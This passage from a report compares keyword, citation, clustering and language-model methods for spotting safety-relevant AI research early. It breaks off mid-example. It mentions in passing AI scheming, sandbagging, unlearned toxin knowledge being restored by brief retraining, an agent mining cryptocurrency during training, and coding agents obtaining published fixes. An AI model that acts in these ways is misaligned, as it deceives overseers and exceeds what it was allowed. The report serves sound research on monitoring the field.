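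The false alarms in this test are hard to interpret. The safety terms wrongly matched 41% of irrelevant papers, and the ethics terms 56%. If the irrelevant papers were all unrelated NeurIPS papers, the full search should have passed more than half of NeurIPS, but it passed only 13%. This may be because the test counted ethics papers as irrelevant for the safety terms, and safety papers as irrelevant for the ethics terms. The two fields share a lot of vocabulary, so that would produce many false alarms even if the lists match far fewer than half of ordinary papers.

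Nobody seems to have checked the 90,498 papers that the keyword search discarded. The check on the language model used only papers that had matched a keyword. If 1% of the discarded papers were relevant, the search would have missed about 900, and its recall would be at most 88%. The search is also harder to reuse because the published list contains only 81 of the 114 safety terms.

### A query on six papers

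Applying the query "safe* OR align* OR jailbreak*" to the main titles of six papers from 2025 and 2026 shows the different kinds of error. A paper counts as relevant if it meets the draft criterion.

| Title | Matching word | Relevant? | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* | Safety | Yes, though borderline | Hit |
| *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* | Safety | Probably not | False hit |
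| *AI Safety for Everyone* | Safety | No | False hit |
| *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* | Safety | No | False hit |
| *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* | None | Probably | Miss |
| *MiMo-V2.6* | None | Yes | Miss |

The query flags four papers, only one of which is relevant, and misses the other two relevant papers. Its precision is therefore 25% and its recall 33%. These percentages mean little in themselves, because the papers illustrate types of error and are not a random sample.

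All three false hits are about AI safety research, but none reports a new failure or danger. No short list of keywords can separate them from the relevant papers, because papers about safety research use the same vocabulary as the research itself.

Adding "harms" to the query recovers *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* and raises recall to 67%. *MiMo-V2.6* is harder to find because its title is a product name. A searcher could add the names of known models, but that would return every paper that uses one of them and still miss new models.

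Searching abstracts as well as titles finds more relevant papers, but also more papers that mention a danger only in passing. For example, the abstract of *Mind the Gap!* refers to "scheming" behaviour, meaning that a system pursues hidden aims while appearing to cooperate. A search for "scheming" would return the paper, although it contains no experiment on any AI system.

### Why keywords fail

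Many words in safety research have other meanings. "Alignment" can mean matching up two DNA sequences or linking images to their captions, and "conservative" causes similar confusion in reinforcement learning. In statistics, a *safe screening rule* discards variables before the main calculation, and is "safe" only in the sense that it never discards one that the final answer needs. *Is the Rush to Machine Learning Jeopardizing Safety?* (Askarpour, Wassyng and colleagues, 2021) lists two papers on such rules among its 140 on machine learning in safety-critical systems. The selection procedure included reading abstracts and introductions and then scanning the full text, so human readers can miss the difference too.

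Keyword searches can miss papers that use new terms, because a term can enter the literature well before anyone adds it to a list. The AI keywords that CSET developed in 2019 and 2020 include "support vector machine" and "restricted Boltzmann machine", both older techniques, but not "language model" or "transformer", the design behind most current language models. The list still finds many papers on language models through general terms such as "natural language processing". Roytburg and Miller's published safety terms include "sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming on a test) but not "scheming", even though it appears in their own abstract.

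Other papers use no safety vocabulary. Askarpour and colleagues suspected that many researchers who apply machine learning to cars and similar systems never call those systems "safety-critical". So they searched two conferences on vehicles and transport, where safety is always at stake, for machine learning terms alone. They found many papers on using machine learning in vehicles but almost none on whether the resulting systems were safe, a gap that their first search had not shown. The same approach could work for incidental results. For example, a group could screen every paper on training agents with reinforcement learning, whether or not it mentions safety. A much smaller share of those papers would be relevant, so there would be more false alarms.

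### Keyword search compared with other methods

Schoeberl and colleagues compared CSET's keyword list with three other ways of finding AI papers. The "fields of study" method compares a paper's text with descriptions of academic fields drawn partly from Wikipedia. The Map of Science method groups papers by citation and counts a whole group as AI if most of its papers appear to be about AI. The arXiv classifier was trained on the categories assigned to arXiv papers. The researchers treated those categories as the correct labels for arXiv papers, and also checked how many papers from 13 leading AI conferences each method found.

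| Method | Precision on arXiv | Recall on arXiv | Recall on conference papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 79% | 62% | 50% |
| Fields of study | 80% | 64% | 44% |
| Map of Science | 89% | 72% | 76% |
| arXiv classifier | 89% | 87% | 81% |

Keyword search missed half of the conference papers, even though every paper at those conferences should have counted. The classifier did much better, but it was trained on the same kind of labels that the arXiv test used, and its training data included many of the conference papers. The Map of Science used an earlier version of the classifier to decide which groups were about AI, so its good results aren't independent evidence for citation methods.

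The study measured searches for AI papers, which are much more common than safety-relevant results. About 16% of the papers in the classifier's test set were about AI. If that share holds for the keyword test too, the keywords wrongly flagged about 3% of non-AI papers. If 2% of papers were safety-relevant, a list of safety keywords with the same recall and false-alarm rate would have a precision of only 29%. The actual precision would probably be lower, because "neural network" marks an AI paper far more clearly than "safe" marks a safety-relevant result.

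Keywords may still be useful alongside other methods. When Schoeberl and colleagues ran all four methods on about 72 million publications, at least one method selected 5 million, but all four selected only 595,000. Of the papers that the keywords selected, 28% appeared in no other method's results. Without correct labels for those papers, nobody can tell how many were relevant, but a group could estimate the share for its own search by reading a few hundred of the papers that only keywords found.

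### How a search ages

The results of even a good query go out of date. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh searched Web of Science and Scopus, two large databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, for papers that combined a term for AI with "safe*", "robust*" or "align*". They added papers by following citations from 11 influential ones, which gave 2,783 candidates, and kept 383 after reading. They finished searching on 1 November 2023, and the review came out in February 2025. At arXiv's recent rate of 286 AI papers a day, about 130,000 papers would have appeared in those fifteen months, too late for the review to consider. They acknowledge that a one-off search covers the field only up to the date it is run, and that they may have missed important work by leaving out most preprints.

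The wording of the query also becomes outdated. It includes "frontier AI" but not "language model" or "jailbreak", so it would miss a paper whose abstract mentions only jailbreaks in large language models. The wording also affected which papers the review found. The largest group deals with noise and outliers in data, a standard concern of researchers who use the word "robust". This supports the review's argument that safety research covers more than catastrophic risk, but most of those papers would be of little use in a search for new dangers.

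Updating a keyword list doesn't always improve it. Schoeberl and colleagues tried two ways of maintaining CSET's AI keywords that took fewer resources, and the terms from 2019 and 2020 performed better than either. But those keywords are for broad techniques, whose names change slowly, whereas safety researchers coin new terms whenever they notice a new kind of failure.

An early-detection search should therefore run at least weekly, with a dated record of the query so that a rise in matches caused by a changed query isn't mistaken for a rise in research. Each new term should also be searched for in older papers, since some authors will have used it before it was listed. For Roytburg and Miller, adding "scheming" would mean searching all 102,329 papers again. The search would take a computer minutes, and most of the work would be reading the results.

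## Following citations and clusters of papers

Keyword searches miss papers that describe a known problem in unfamiliar words. These papers usually cite earlier work on the problem, so a searcher can find them by following citations. Citations also show which papers other researchers are using, and several groups have used them to predict which new work will matter.

### Four methods on six papers

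Suppose the literature consists of six papers.

- **A** (2020) presents a way to make a language model forget selected facts.
- **B** (2023) uses that method to remove a model's knowledge about toxins. It cites A.
- **C**, posted three months ago, reports that B's approach also works on larger models. It cites A and B.
- **D**, posted this week, shows that an hour of further training restores the knowledge. It cites B and C.
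- **E**, also posted this week, is about compressing models. An appendix mentions that the compressed models refuse fewer harmful requests. It cites none of the other five.
- **F** (2024), by privacy researchers, recovers personal records that a model was supposed to have forgotten. It cites none of the others, and nobody has cited it.

D, E and F contain the worrying results. The searcher starts from B, the *seed paper*.

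The simplest method is to follow citations in both directions. Starting from paper B, a searcher finds A in its reference list and uses a citation database to find C and D, which cite B. The searcher then repeats both steps from each new paper until nothing new turns up. In this example, that takes one round, but real searches grow fast. If every paper cites 40 others, two steps backward can lead to 1,600 papers, so searchers usually discard irrelevant papers after each step.

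A program can also sort the whole literature into citation clusters in advance. A, B, C and D would form one cluster, and anyone who looked up B would see the other three at once.

Ranking by early citation growth gives a very different result. C, a reassuring paper, comes first with one citation in three months, ahead of B with two in three years and A with two in six years. The three worrying papers, D, E and F, have no citations and come last.

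Recommending papers by text similarity needs no citations. A program called an embedding model turns each title and abstract into a list of numbers, so that texts about similar things get similar lists. A common way to compare two lists *u* and *v* is cosine similarity:

similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|).

The top line multiplies the lists number by number and adds the results, and the bottom line divides that sum by the lengths of the lists. The score is 1 when the lists point in the same direction and close to 0 when they have little in common. The papers most similar to B would probably include F, which describes much the same problem, as well as A, C and D.

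None of the methods leads from B to E. A searcher could find E by using a paper on compression as another seed, but would then have to read a lot about compression.

### How a program finds clusters

CSET's map of the scientific literature is the main example of clustering at scale. The current version, ETO's *Map of Science*, has over 91,000 clusters. To build them, ETO uses the Leiden algorithm, which looks for the grouping with the highest *modularity*. This is the share of links that fall inside clusters, minus the share that would do so by chance. In its standard form,

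*Q* = Σ [*L*c / *L* − (*d*c / 2*L*)²],

where *L* is the number of links in the network, *L*c is the number inside cluster *c*, and *d*c counts the ends of links that belong to papers in *c*. Take two groups of three papers, in which every paper is linked to the other two in its group, and let one citation join the groups. There are seven links. Treating the groups as separate clusters gives a *Q* of 2 × (3/7 − (7/14)²), or 0.36, whereas putting all six papers together gives 0. The algorithm would keep the groups apart.

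Real clusters match subjects much less neatly. *AI Research Funding Portfolios and Extreme Growth* (Rahkovsky, Toney and colleagues, 2021) tested an earlier version of the map on 1.6 million review articles, whose reference lists tend to cover one coherent subject. On average, only 24% of a review's references were in the same cluster as the review. Some of the rest were no doubt general background, but a searcher who read only one cluster could miss much of what an expert would include in the subject.

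Citations can also join papers that have little to do with each other. According to ETO's *Big changes to the Map of Science*, the map's old clusters sometimes mixed very different subjects because one article happened to cite another. Since December 2025 the map has combined citations with text similarity. This should make clusters easier to interpret, but it also makes them depend partly on vocabulary, which citation methods were meant to avoid.

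### Clusters in three areas of AI safety

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, used CSET's map to look for work on robustness, interpretability (understanding how models work inside) and reward learning (having a system learn its goal from people). They searched with keywords rather than seed papers. They took the keywords from three documents summarising safety research and left out terms that were too widely used, such as "distributional shift".

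They then narrowed the clusters in three steps. First they listed the 42 clusters in which at least 5% of papers contained a keyword and at least half were about AI. Next they read 20 to 30 titles from each and cut the list to 13. Finally they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample from each remaining cluster and dropped any cluster in which less than 40% of papers were relevant. This left eight clusters, with 15,197 papers.

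| Area | Clusters | Papers | Estimated share relevant | Main contents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 3 | 6,154 | 79–96% | Inputs designed to make a model fail |
| Interpretability | 2 | 5,004 | 79–86% | Explaining neural networks, extracting decision rules |
| Reward learning | 3 | 4,039 | 62–81% | Robots learning from people |

The estimates have a margin of error of about ten percentage points. The reward learning estimates are less certain, because the appendix gives 56% for one cluster and the main text gives 81% for the same cluster.

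The 5% threshold was the most useful part of the design. It let in clusters where up to 95% of the papers used none of the keywords, so the search could find relevant work that used different terms. But much of the work it found was only loosely related to safety. Toner and Acharya call reward learning an awkward fit, because many of the papers seemed to be about making robots more responsive to their users.

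The search also missed work that clearly belonged to the field. It excluded the cluster containing *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, the 2016 research agenda, because fewer than half of the cluster's 1,268 papers were about AI. The cluster also included books on the future of machine intelligence and papers on the philosophy of mind. Toner and Acharya noticed it and described it in an appendix. The five clusters they dropped at the last step were all on their interpretability list and, by their estimates, contained about 500 relevant papers. They also expected more relevant work to be scattered across clusters on other subjects, such as ordinary reinforcement learning.

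Those scattered papers matter most for early detection. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* report, which describes coding agents that obtained published fixes, would probably be placed in a cluster on reinforcement learning or language models. Very few papers in that cluster would contain a safety keyword, so the cluster would fail the first test.

Toner and Acharya suggest that safety may make up less than 1% of AI research, because their eight clusters held about 15,000 papers and all clusters that were mostly about AI held 1.9 million. They covered only three areas and missed papers in those, so the true share could easily have been higher. The figure measures how many papers are about safety as a topic, so it can't be used as the base rate for safety-relevant results.

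### Showing clusters to experts

Probasco and Schoeberl (*Staying Current with Emerging Technology Trends*, 2024) used the map in a five-step procedure to bring unfamiliar research to experts' attention.

1. Collect papers that matter to an organisation. They used papers by authors affiliated with the US Department of Defense.
2. Find the clusters that contain those papers.
3. Measure how fast each cluster is growing and how often other clusters cite it.
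4. Select a small number of clusters and prepare a description of each.
5. Give the descriptions to experts and lead a discussion.

The second step ruled out surprisingly few clusters, since 34,387 of the 85,643 contained at least one defence paper. Probasco and Schoeberl therefore kept only clusters where a defence paper was central or highly cited, papers in another cluster cited a defence paper, and at least half of the cluster was about AI. They also looked for clusters with many *export citations* (citations from papers in other clusters), which might show that an idea was moving into new uses. To be fair to young and small clusters, they compared each cluster only with others of similar age and size. That left 17 clusters, which six experts received a week before the workshop.

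A cluster on forged images surprised the experts, who had known little about it and thought it might matter for disinformation. They also noticed that several clusters on robots and navigation could be important together. But large language models were missing from the list, two years after the release of ChatGPT. Probasco and Schoeberl explain that papers lag behind discoveries and that their criteria had left this research out. The experts noticed the gap only because they already knew about language models, so they might have missed a gap in a less famous field.

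In the workshop, automatically extracted phrases such as "proposed method" were useful only as shorthand, and the experts had to read titles and abstracts to understand a cluster. Experts with large personal networks for following research gained the least. When Probasco and Schoeberl ranked clusters by their share of defence papers, the top ones were predictable. A group that started from known safety-relevant results might likewise learn more from clusters containing only one or two of those results than from clusters full of safety research. But one workshop with six people can't establish how often the method finds something important, and Probasco and Schoeberl did not measure precision or recall.

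### Predicting which clusters will grow

If searchers knew which areas were about to grow, they could start reading them early. Rahkovsky and colleagues tried to predict which clusters would increase their share of world publications by at least 8% a year for three years. They scored each cluster on four measures, each adjusted to a common scale:

score = 0.473 × youth of papers + 0.292 × closeness to peak + 0.113 × papers in leading sources + 0.1 × youth of citations.

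The youth of a cluster's papers is the average of 1/(age + 1), so a paper from this year counts as 1 and a paper from two years ago as 1/3. Closeness to peak is highest for clusters whose share of publications is now at its maximum. The model therefore mostly predicts that young clusters that are still rising will keep rising.

The model covered the 55,975 clusters with at least 20 papers in the past year, and Rahkovsky and colleagues flagged the 2,000 with the highest scores. Of 600 AI clusters, they expected 161 to grow this fast between May 2020 and May 2023. Interpretable machine learning ranked first among those on general AI, and bias and fairness ranked fourth. The minimum of 20 papers keeps the forecasts stable but leaves out new problems that only a few teams are studying.

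They tested the model on past data using the critical success index:

index = correct flags / (correct flags + false alarms + misses).

The filter in the batch of 1,000 papers would score 15/(15 + 35 + 5), or 0.27. The forecasting model averaged 0.17 over all clusters and 0.19 over AI clusters. The AI score ranged from 0.08 to 0.43, mainly because the clustering algorithm starts from a random point and different runs produced different AI clusters. A good score on one run is therefore weak evidence that the model forecasts well.

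The index cannot exceed precision, because it divides the same number of correct flags by a larger total, so an average of 0.17 implies an average precision of at least 17% on past data. ETO's *Predicting Areas of Extreme Growth with the Map of Science* reports that the model did worse in use, when only about 10% of the clusters it flagged grew as predicted. ETO also says that under 9% of all clusters fall into the extreme-growth class. If the true figure was close to 9%, the flags were barely better than choosing clusters at random.

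ETO has replaced the model with a neural network that uses 141 measures, including publication trends, the share of preprints and the number of international collaborations. ETO reports "huge gains in predictive power". But it tested the network on a fifth of the clusters over the same forecast years as the training data, 2015 to 2022, so the test shows that the network can handle unfamiliar clusters, not how well it will do in later years. The old model's performance fell when it had to forecast years that hadn't happened yet.

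Even a perfect forecast would only identify an area. Someone would still have to find the important results in it, and a dangerous result can appear in a shrinking cluster.

### Predicting the impact of single papers

In *Learning on knowledge graph dynamics provides an early warning of impactful research*, Weis and Jacobson (2021) tried to predict the impact of individual papers. Their system, DELPHI, looks for patterns in how papers, authors and citations became connected over time. It treats a paper as high-impact if its centrality, adjusted for age, is in the top 5%. Centrality measures how well connected a paper is in that network. The top 5% of papers accounted for over 35% of all impact on the same measure. Weis and Jacobson also tried thresholds up to 25%, and the system still worked.

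DELPHI, a program for predicting which papers will have high impact, used papers from 42 life sciences journals. *SCIENTIFIC QUALITY*, an article in the Swiss research magazine Horizons, reports that DELPHI used 29 indicators and judged correctly in 19 of 20 cases whether a paper would reach the top 5%. Taken literally, that result is unimpressive, because a program that always answered "no" would do equally well. The figure appears to come from a different test, in which DELPHI had to recognise 20 landmark biotechnologies in retrospect. Finding 19 of them is impressive recall, but the test cannot measure false alarms because it included only famous successes.

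The project aimed partly to help overlooked researchers. MIT Media Lab's *Scaling Science* describes a search for "hidden gem" research that lacks the high early citation counts typical of well-known groups. However, DELPHI still depends on some reaction to a paper. Weis told MIT News that it works by "tracking the early spread of ideas". To rank papers from 2018, Weis and Jacobson used data from 2018 and 2019. That may be early enough for a funder or an investor, but a developer who needs to know about a broken safeguard before the next training run could easily get the warning too late.

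Newer measures don't remove the delay. One widely used index measures how disruptive a paper is by checking whether the papers that cite it also cite its references. Rock-Torcivia (2026), in *Machine learning rewrites the rules for measuring scientific disruption*, reports on researchers who consider that index unreliable when several teams make the same discovery at once. They give each paper two lists of numbers, one for the research it builds on and one for the research it inspires, but the second can't be produced until that later research is published.

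A program could avoid the wait for citations by predicting a paper's impact from its text alone. It would be trained on older abstracts and their citation counts, and could then score a new abstract on the day it appears. But citation counts reflect what readers have paid attention to in the past, so the program might give a low score to a serious warning on a subject they usually ignore.

### Attention and delayed recognition

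All these predictions rely on citations or connections as signs of importance. This is a poor assumption for safety, because researchers cite papers for many reasons. They may cite a new benchmark hundreds of times because it is convenient, even if it reveals no new danger, and rarely cite a paper that shows a safety test is faulty.

In other sciences, important published criticism can receive little attention. *The origin, consequence, and visibility of criticism in science* (2024) examines over 3,000 letters, published in four prominent journals, that criticised particular papers. There was no evidence that the letters changed how often those papers were later cited. The letters received only a small fraction of the citations that the criticised papers did, mostly from researchers in closely related fields. If machine learning is similar, a safeguard could remain well known while few researchers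 learn that it has been refuted.

Some papers also go unnoticed for years before becoming influential. Van Raan (2004), in *Sleeping Beauties in Science*, gave them their name and considered them rare. Ke and colleagues (2015), in *Defining and Identifying Sleeping Beauties in Science*, objected that earlier counts depended on arbitrary thresholds for how long a paper had to sleep. They drew a straight line from a paper's citations in its first year to those in its peak year and measured how far below the line it stayed:

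*B* = Σ (*l*t − *c*t) / max(1, *c*t).

Here *c*t is the number of citations in year *t*, *l*t is the height of the line in that year, and the sum runs from publication to the peak. A paper with no citations for ten years and then 20 in year ten has a *B* of 90. One whose citations rise by two a year to the same peak has a *B* of 0.

Ke and colleagues applied this measure to 22 million papers and found that delay varies continuously, with no clear gap between sleeping beauties and other papers. Many of the most delayed papers eventually became important in a different discipline. *B* can't help find such papers early, because calculating it requires the year in which citations peak. A paper with few citations after five years looks the same whether or not it will be needed later.

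### Communities that rarely work together

Citation searches depend on authors knowing about each other's work. If two communities rarely read each other, a search that starts in one may never reach the other, as with F in the toy network. AI safety and AI ethics are an obvious case to check, since both study harmful behaviour in AI systems.

The best available evidence concerns collaboration. Roytburg and Miller linked co-authors across their 6,442 conference papers, leaving out anyone with only one paper, and found that 83.1% of links joined authors in the same category. They also found that 16.9% of pairs of one safety author and one ethics author could be connected through at most five co-authorship links, compared with 21.5% when they shuffled the labels at random.

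The fields are clearly separate, but some of the other figures are weaker evidence of a divide than they seem. The top 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest paths between safety and ethics. With shuffled labels they still lie on 86.4%, so nearly all of this concentration comes from the shape of the network and would exist without any divide between the fields. The labels are also rough. An author counts as purely safety or purely ethics if their papers match only that field's keywords, and about half the authors in the network matched both lists.

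Roytburg and Miller measured co-authorship because they consider it a clearer sign of collaboration than citation, though they accept that it doesn't capture the influence of reading and citing. A safety researcher can cite ethics papers for years without co-authoring a paper with an ethics researcher, so citation searches may cross between the two fields more easily than these figures suggest. Someone would have to count the citations between the fields to check. Until then, including seed papers from both is a sensible precaution.

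### Using reference lists on the first day

Citation methods can find a new paper before anyone has cited it, because they can use its reference list. If paper D cites B, a forward search from B can find D on the day it appears, provided that the database has indexed D's references.

According to its documentation, ETO adds articles roughly once a month and assigns each one to the cluster it cites most. A group could search faster by extracting references directly from each day's preprints. ICLR's check for invented references shows that this is feasible for thousands of papers, but its false alarms show that automatic title matching goes wrong fairly often.

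A paper's references indicate its subject better than its importance. They also place new work in old categories. ETO last rebuilt its clusters in 2025, using only articles published more than 1,000 days earlier to keep the clusters stable. The map's basic structure therefore comes from papers written before about the end of 2022, when ChatGPT appeared. ETO adds later papers to these clusters but doesn't create new ones between rebuilds, so the first papers on a new kind of failure will be spread among older subjects.

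Reference lists are most useful for question 3 of the draft criterion, which asks whether a safeguard, test or training method has failed. Anyone who reports such a failure will almost certainly cite the work that introduced the method. A group could therefore list the few dozen methods developers rely on most and check every new paper that cites them. Popular methods are often cited in passing, so someone would still need to read the sentence around each citation. The search would also miss system cards and forum posts, which often have no reference list that a database can read. It would miss papers like E too, whose authors may not realise that their result is relevant to a safeguard.

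## Sorting titles and abstracts with classifiers and language models

A classifier can weigh everything in a title and abstract together, whereas a keyword search selects a paper because of one word and a citation search because of one reference. Until recently, building a classifier required thousands of labelled examples. Researchers can now also write an instruction in plain English and have a language model apply it to every new paper.

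### ETO's AI safety classifier

ETO built its classifier to supply the AI safety figures in its Research Almanac. Staff first labelled 2,806 articles by hand, using ETO's topic-based definition. To get more training data, ETO then used *weak supervision*, in which people write rough labelling rules and a program applies them to articles nobody has read.

1. ETO added 15,000 unlabelled articles that its AI classifier had marked as being about AI. It set aside 15% of the combined collection for writing rules and 15% for testing, and kept 70% for training.
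2. Using the first portion, ETO wrote 83 rules. Of these, 69 looked for particular words or patterns, publication venues or dates. The other 14 depended on which cluster of similar texts an article belonged to.
3. Each rule gave an article a label, or no label if it didn't apply. At least one rule applied to 99% of the articles in the first portion, and about five applied to the average article. The rules contradicted each other on 10.5%.
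4. A program called Snorkel Flow combined the rules' labels into one provisional label per article.
5. ETO trained a logistic regression on the provisional labels.

A logistic regression gives each feature of a text, such as the presence of a word, a weight. It adds the weights up and turns the total *z* into a probability:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

A total of 0 gives 50%, 2 gives 88% and −2 gives 12%. The regression can learn from words that aren't in any rule. If articles that match a rule for "adversarial example" also tend to contain "perturbation", that word gets a positive weight, and the classifier can flag an article that contains "perturbation" but not "adversarial example".

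On the hand-labelled test articles, the classifier had a precision of 73.1% and a recall of 79.8%. ETO also reports an F1 of 76.3%. F1 combines the two figures:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is always closer to the lower of precision and recall. For a filter that flags every paper at a base rate of 2%, the ordinary average of precision and recall is 51%, but F1 is only 4%. F1's weakness for early detection is that it gives precision and recall equal weight. If ETO's precision and recall were swapped, F1 would be the same, but the classifier would miss 27% of relevant articles instead of 20%.

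The decimals in these figures overstate their precision. If ETO divided the hand-labelled articles in the same proportions as the rest, the test used about 420 of them, about 130 of which were relevant, so the recall has a margin of error of about seven percentage points. The classifier seems to date from 2023, and ETO's log of major changes lists no retraining since, so its word rules may well predate much of the current vocabulary.

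A classifier's accuracy also depends on the subject. *Identifying the Development and Application of Artificial Intelligence in Scientific Text* (Dunham, Melot and Murdick, 2020), from an earlier CSET project, trained separate classifiers on arXiv's subject categories. F1 was 86% for language processing and 84% for computer vision, but only 59% for machine learning, where the classifier found fewer than half of the papers. This may be because machine learning covers a much wider range of work than the other two. Safety-relevant results are even more varied, since they can appear in a paper on almost any AI topic.

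### Language models that follow instructions

In *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research*, Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) used a language model, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash, to find papers on the development of large language models and on the design and manufacture of computer chips. They first prompted it to summarize each title and abstract in one sentence covering the paper's motivation, research task and methods. They then prompted it to decide from that summary whether the paper was relevant to language models, chips or neither. They still had to label a small set of papers to develop the prompts and a larger random sample to test them, but far fewer than they would have needed to train a classifier.

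The method found every paper on language-model development in the test sample, but Aiken and colleagues don't say how many such papers the sample contained. If there were only 20, a method that misses one paper in ten would still have about a 12% chance of finding them all.

A group looking for safety-relevant results would need to change the first prompt, because a summary of motivation, task and methods leaves out what the experiment found. An abstract about training software agents might mention that one of them began mining cryptocurrency, but the summary would probably describe only the training, so the second prompt could not detect the result. Asking for the main findings and any unexpected behaviour would fix this with almost no extra computation.

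The 2026 count of conference papers used one model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, for all its labelling. The model processed the titles and abstracts of all 55,794 papers accepted at ICLR and ICML from 2019 to 2026 and at NeurIPS from 2019 to 2025. It put each paper into one of four classes: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers (4.2%) as safety, then gave each of these one of 17 subtopics and a score on a seven-point scale for how central safety was to the paper. The study's authors decided against scoring relevance to extreme risks.

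| Year | Share labelled AI safety | Papers labelled AI safety | All accepted papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (without NeurIPS) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The researchers published their prompts, the full rubric and the model's reasoning for every paper, so anyone can look for mistakes. They did not publish a comparison with human labels, so the precision and recall are unknown. In their table, the model labelled only 9 papers from 2019 as safety, so it wrongly flagged at most 0.3% of that year's papers, and false alarms at a constant rate can't explain a 25-fold rise. The rate may have gone up, though, since ordinary papers on language models now use words such as "alignment" far more than in 2019. If the model wrongly flagged 2% of the 2026 papers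 that weren't about safety, about 220 of the 999 it labelled as safety that year would be mistakes.

The researchers also note that the boundary between safety and the neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and that counting only accepted papers leaves out preprints, workshop papers and blog posts, where much safety work appears. The labels describe topics, so 8.3% is not an estimate of the base rate of safety-relevant results. Interpretability is the largest subtopic, and many of its 657 papers probably contain nothing that would change anyone's decisions.

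The researchers looked for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders in the 2026 safety papers whose full text they could get, and found such links in only 150 of 954. A searcher who followed only the organisations on that list would see less than a fifth of these papers, even allowing for the tenth of affiliations that the researchers think they missed.

*The Guardrail*, a free website, applies the same kind of screening to new work. It downloads papers from arXiv every day and has Gemini 3 Flash judge whether each is relevant to AI safety. The model also sorts papers into ten categories and 52 narrower tags and summarizes each abstract in a sentence or two. A weekly email digest lists the ten papers ranked highest for significance and novelty. The Guardrail (2026) reviewed 978 papers for one digest in March and 856 for the next. UNU's figures work out to about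 2,000 new AI papers a week, so the site may draw on only some of arXiv's categories.

The site's developer says the model "catches most things" but acknowledges that it misses some relevant papers and includes some irrelevant ones, and gives no rates for either error. The digest also has a fixed length, so it has to leave out at least ten results in a week with 20 important ones, and it fills up with less important papers in a quiet week.

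| What the system looks for | Method | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety research (ETO) | Trained classifier | 73% | 80% |
| Cybersecurity (Aiken and colleagues) | Trained classifier | 80% | 75% |
| Language-model development (Aiken and colleagues) | Two prompts | 88% | 100% |
| Chip design and manufacture (Aiken and colleagues) | Two prompts | 86% | 73% |
| AI safety research (2026 conference count) | Prompt | Not published | Not published |
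| AI safety research (*The Guardrail*) | Prompt | Not published | Not published |

Only the first row gives measured error rates for AI safety, and those rates are for sorting papers by topic. Nobody seems to have published error rates for a program that looks for safety-relevant results.

### Tests against human reviewers

Far more evidence comes from systematic reviews, which try to collect every study on a narrow question. Reviewers screen thousands of titles and abstracts by hand, so researchers can compare a model's decisions with the reviewers' decisions. Most of the tests from 2025 and 2026 are in medicine.

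*Using large language models to directly screen electronic databases* (Tran, Grana Possamai and colleagues, 2025) reports the test most like screening a live flow of publications. It used all 6,377 records on diabetes that the medical database PubMed listed for September 2024. Two people checked each record and found 210 reports of randomised trials. GPT-4o-mini flagged 1,080 records, including all 210 trials, a precision of 19%. A standard keyword filter flagged twice as many and missed one trial, whose abstract used "RCT" instead of a word beginning with "random". Screening with GPT-4o-mini cost about $0.0005 per abstract.

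Results vary widely elsewhere. In *Closing the screening gap but not the writing gap*, which covers two topics in liver disease, models found 82–93% of the relevant studies and wrongly kept only 1–5% of the others. *Prompt engineering of large language models for paper screening* tested 515 prompts on four medical reviews. On average, the models found 84% of the relevant studies but wrongly kept 63% of the irrelevant ones. The prompts with the highest F1 scores wrongly kept only 34% but found just 72% of the relevant studies, which is a poor trade-off for anyone worried about missing relevant work.

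*Artificial intelligence-driven study selection in systematic reviews* tested language models on five reviews. In one of them, only 20 of 3,966 records were eligible, which is about as rare as relevant papers are likely to be in early detection. Across the five reviews, Llama 3.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash found at least 90% of the eligible studies and removed between 62% and 97% of the reading. Qwen 2.5 removed more of the reading but found only 77–89% of the eligible studies. In the review with 20 eligible studies, a single miss changes recall by five percentage points, so small differences between models there mean little. These models are older, and current ones may do better.

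A newer model did not do better than people when the criterion was hard to define. Figalová, Huestegge and Böckler-Raettig (2026), in *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review*, compared human and model screening for a psychology review of what people's gaze means to others. A paper could track eye movements without being relevant, or be relevant without using the expected terms. Of the 316 papers found to be eligible, the lead reviewer, a team of four assistants and GPT-5.4 each found 82–83%. Gemini 3.1 found 84% but kept 57% of all records, compared with 42–45% for the others. The true shares of eligible papers found could be lower, because nobody read the full text of papers that the review's own screeners had all rejected.

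Figalová and colleagues also ran GPT-5.4 twice with the same instructions and files. The two runs had almost the same recall but differed on 94 of 1,131 records, including 29 eligible papers that only one run kept. Keeping every paper that either run selected would have raised recall to about 87%. They tested two models with the records submitted both all at once and in batches, and each model found fewer eligible papers when it received them all at once.

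There is good reason to doubt that the medical findings would carry over to safety-relevant results. Tran and colleagues call finding randomised trials a relatively simple task, and most trial abstracts state the study's design. *Using full agreement across multiple large language models for title-and-abstract screening* notes that screening for reviews typically involves short, standardised texts and criteria fixed in advance. Whether an AI paper is relevant can depend on what readers already knew, which may change from month to month. Medical reviewers also screen records already narrowed by a keyword search, and the abstracts usually report the main results. A machine learning abstract may describe only a new method and its improvement on a benchmark, while a failed safeguard appears in an appendix. Figalová and colleagues' review is probably a better guide than the liver studies because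 its criterion also required interpretation, although its subject was fixed and at least 28% of the screened records were eligible.

### Why precision falls in the live flow

Suppose 8,000 AI papers appear in a month, close to arXiv's actual rate, and 40 of them contain a safety-relevant result. The 40 and the error rates that follow are invented. The base rate is 0.5%, a quarter of the rate in the earlier batch of 1,000. A filter with 80% recall finds 32 of the 40 and misses 8.

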